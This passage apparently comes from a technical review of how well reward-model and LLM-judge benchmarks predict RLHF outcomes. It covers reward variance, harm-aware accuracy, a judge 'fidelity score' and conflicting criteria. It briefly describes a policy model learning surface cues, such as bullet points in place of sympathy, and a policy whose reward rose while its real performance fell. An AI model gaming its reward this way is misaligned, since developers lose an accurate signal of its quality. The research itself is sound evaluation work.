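Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. For the simple policy model above, they prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with a stand-in reward model sometimes produced a better policy model than training with the true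 reward, because the stand-in's scores varied more.

Rescaling can remove some of the problem. If a developer multiplied all of A's scores by 50, a model would learn faster from A than from B. Developers commonly adjust for scale, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments. But multiplying every score by the same number can't correct a reward model that spreads its scores widely on some prompts and barely at all on others.

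Reward variance also depends on the policy model. If a reward model scores fluent answers about 0.9 and garbled ones about 0.1, the variance is high for a weak policy model that writes both. A stronger policy model that writes only fluent answers gets about the same score for all of them, so the reward model gives it almost no guidance. A benchmark that tests reward models on a fixed set of answers cannot detect this.

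### Errors that do no harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied how individual scoring errors affect training. The most familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad answer, which the policy model then learns to write. But a wrong score has little effect if the policy model almost never writes the answer. It also usually does little damage if it is below the average score of the policy model's own answers, because training makes answers that score below that average less likely.

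Some reward model errors help training, because a mediocre answer can keep the policy model from learning a better one. Suppose a policy model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. In the simple policy model that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push towards an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one. The policy model therefore moves first towards the mediocre answer and can get stuck there. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

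Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define harm-aware accuracy. An item counts as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the chosen answer, average score of the policy model's own answers)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0, the rejected answer scores 2.5, and the policy model's own answers average 3.0. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would push the policy model away from both answers. If the rejected answer scored 3.5, both measures would count it as an error.

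Harm-aware accuracy can therefore never be lower than ordinary accuracy. It could also be misleadingly high, because a reward model that scored the policy model's own answers above everything in the benchmark would get 100%, even if it ranked the benchmark answers badly.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually came closer to the best available improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. A version of the measure that also gave less weight to improbable answers was not consistently better.

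None of the accuracy measures predicted the trained policy models' performance well. All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant. Unfamiliar test prompts don't explain the weak correlations, since the researchers measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training. Results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 or had a GPT model judge the trained policy models.

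### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When an LLM judge explains its verdicts, its reasons can be checked too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points has the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a policy model trained with this judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

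Lai and colleagues first compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. A policy model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse on outside tests even as its reward rose. On the human votes in PPE, RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 62.4% of its correct verdicts, compared with 36.9% for Qwen3-14B.

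The researchers then defined a fidelity score, which is the share of all items where both the verdict and the reasons are right. It equals

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons)

For RRM-32B on PPE, this is 0.651 × (1 − 0.624), or 24.5%. The table shows how well accuracy and the fidelity score predicted the average performance of trained policy models. The last two columns exclude RRM-32B.

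| Benchmark | Accuracy, all judges | Fidelity, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The published correlations cover seven judges, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the contrast between accuracy and the fidelity score. Among the other six, accuracy predicts the trained model's performance fairly well, and the fidelity score predicts it somewhat better. RRM-32B's result still matters, because a developer would want a benchmark to predict that kind of failure. But a single failure is weak evidence that checking judges' reasons would catch others.

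The fidelity score also predicted one comparison incorrectly. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further on correct verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its fidelity score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy model trained with this version still averaged slightly higher than the one trained with the original, at 59.4 against 59.1.

Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were correct worked better than rewarding correct verdicts alone. The policy model's average score rose from 53.9 before training to 61.7. With a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, the policy model averaged 57.6 when the judge was rewarded for correct verdicts alone and 59.7 when its reasons were also checked.

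Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against those of human annotators, but a judge that reasons like Gemini may still have an advantage. They acknowledge that there can be several valid reasons for the same verdict on a pair. Comparing reasons is not possible for ordinary reward models, which return a number without an explanation.

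### Evidence about conflicting criteria

Most of these studies test whether a reward model's overall accuracy predicts the overall quality of the policy model trained with it, so they don't show whether a reward model that handles conflicting criteria well produces a policy model that also handles them well.

| Study | Reward models or judges | Use | Correlation with results | Relevance to conflicting criteria |
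|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-N | 0.87 | Overall accuracy only |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | PPO | 0.55 | Partly, through accuracy against style |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-N and PPO | 0.26 and 0.37 | Differences between users |
| Huo and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Above 0.8 | Separate criteria, but no conflicts |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 | Overall accuracy only |
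| Lai and colleagues, fidelity score | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.92 to 0.96 | Partly, through the reason for a verdict |

The style experiment by Liu and colleagues is the most direct evidence, because Hard pairs set a correct answer against a more polished one. The fidelity score is also relevant because it measures whether a judge relied on the criterion that decided the pair. Neither study tests a conflict between helpfulness and safety.

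Another experiment by Shang and colleagues shows how combining criteria can fail even when every score is exact. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, the model sometimes learned only that one under the first scheme but learned both under the second. In other cases, it learned both under the first scheme, and training failed under the second.

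The two constraints did not conflict, but many reward models combine criteria the same way, by adding their scores with equal weights. An accuracy test would not have predicted the failure, because the first scheme always ranks an answer that meets both constraints above an answer that meets only the easier constraint. The outcome depended on how often the policy model already met each constraint.

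None of these studies tests whether hypervolume over a reward model's accuracies predicts anything about a trained policy model. Hong and colleagues calculated ICRM's hypervolume on safety data but used ICRM to train a policy model only for maths. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by 100 would change neither its accuracies nor the hypervolume calculated from them, but could make training much slower.

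A direct test would need several steerable reward models, each used to train policy models at several balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers could then have people rate the policy models on both criteria and check whether reward models with larger hypervolumes produced better sets of policy models.
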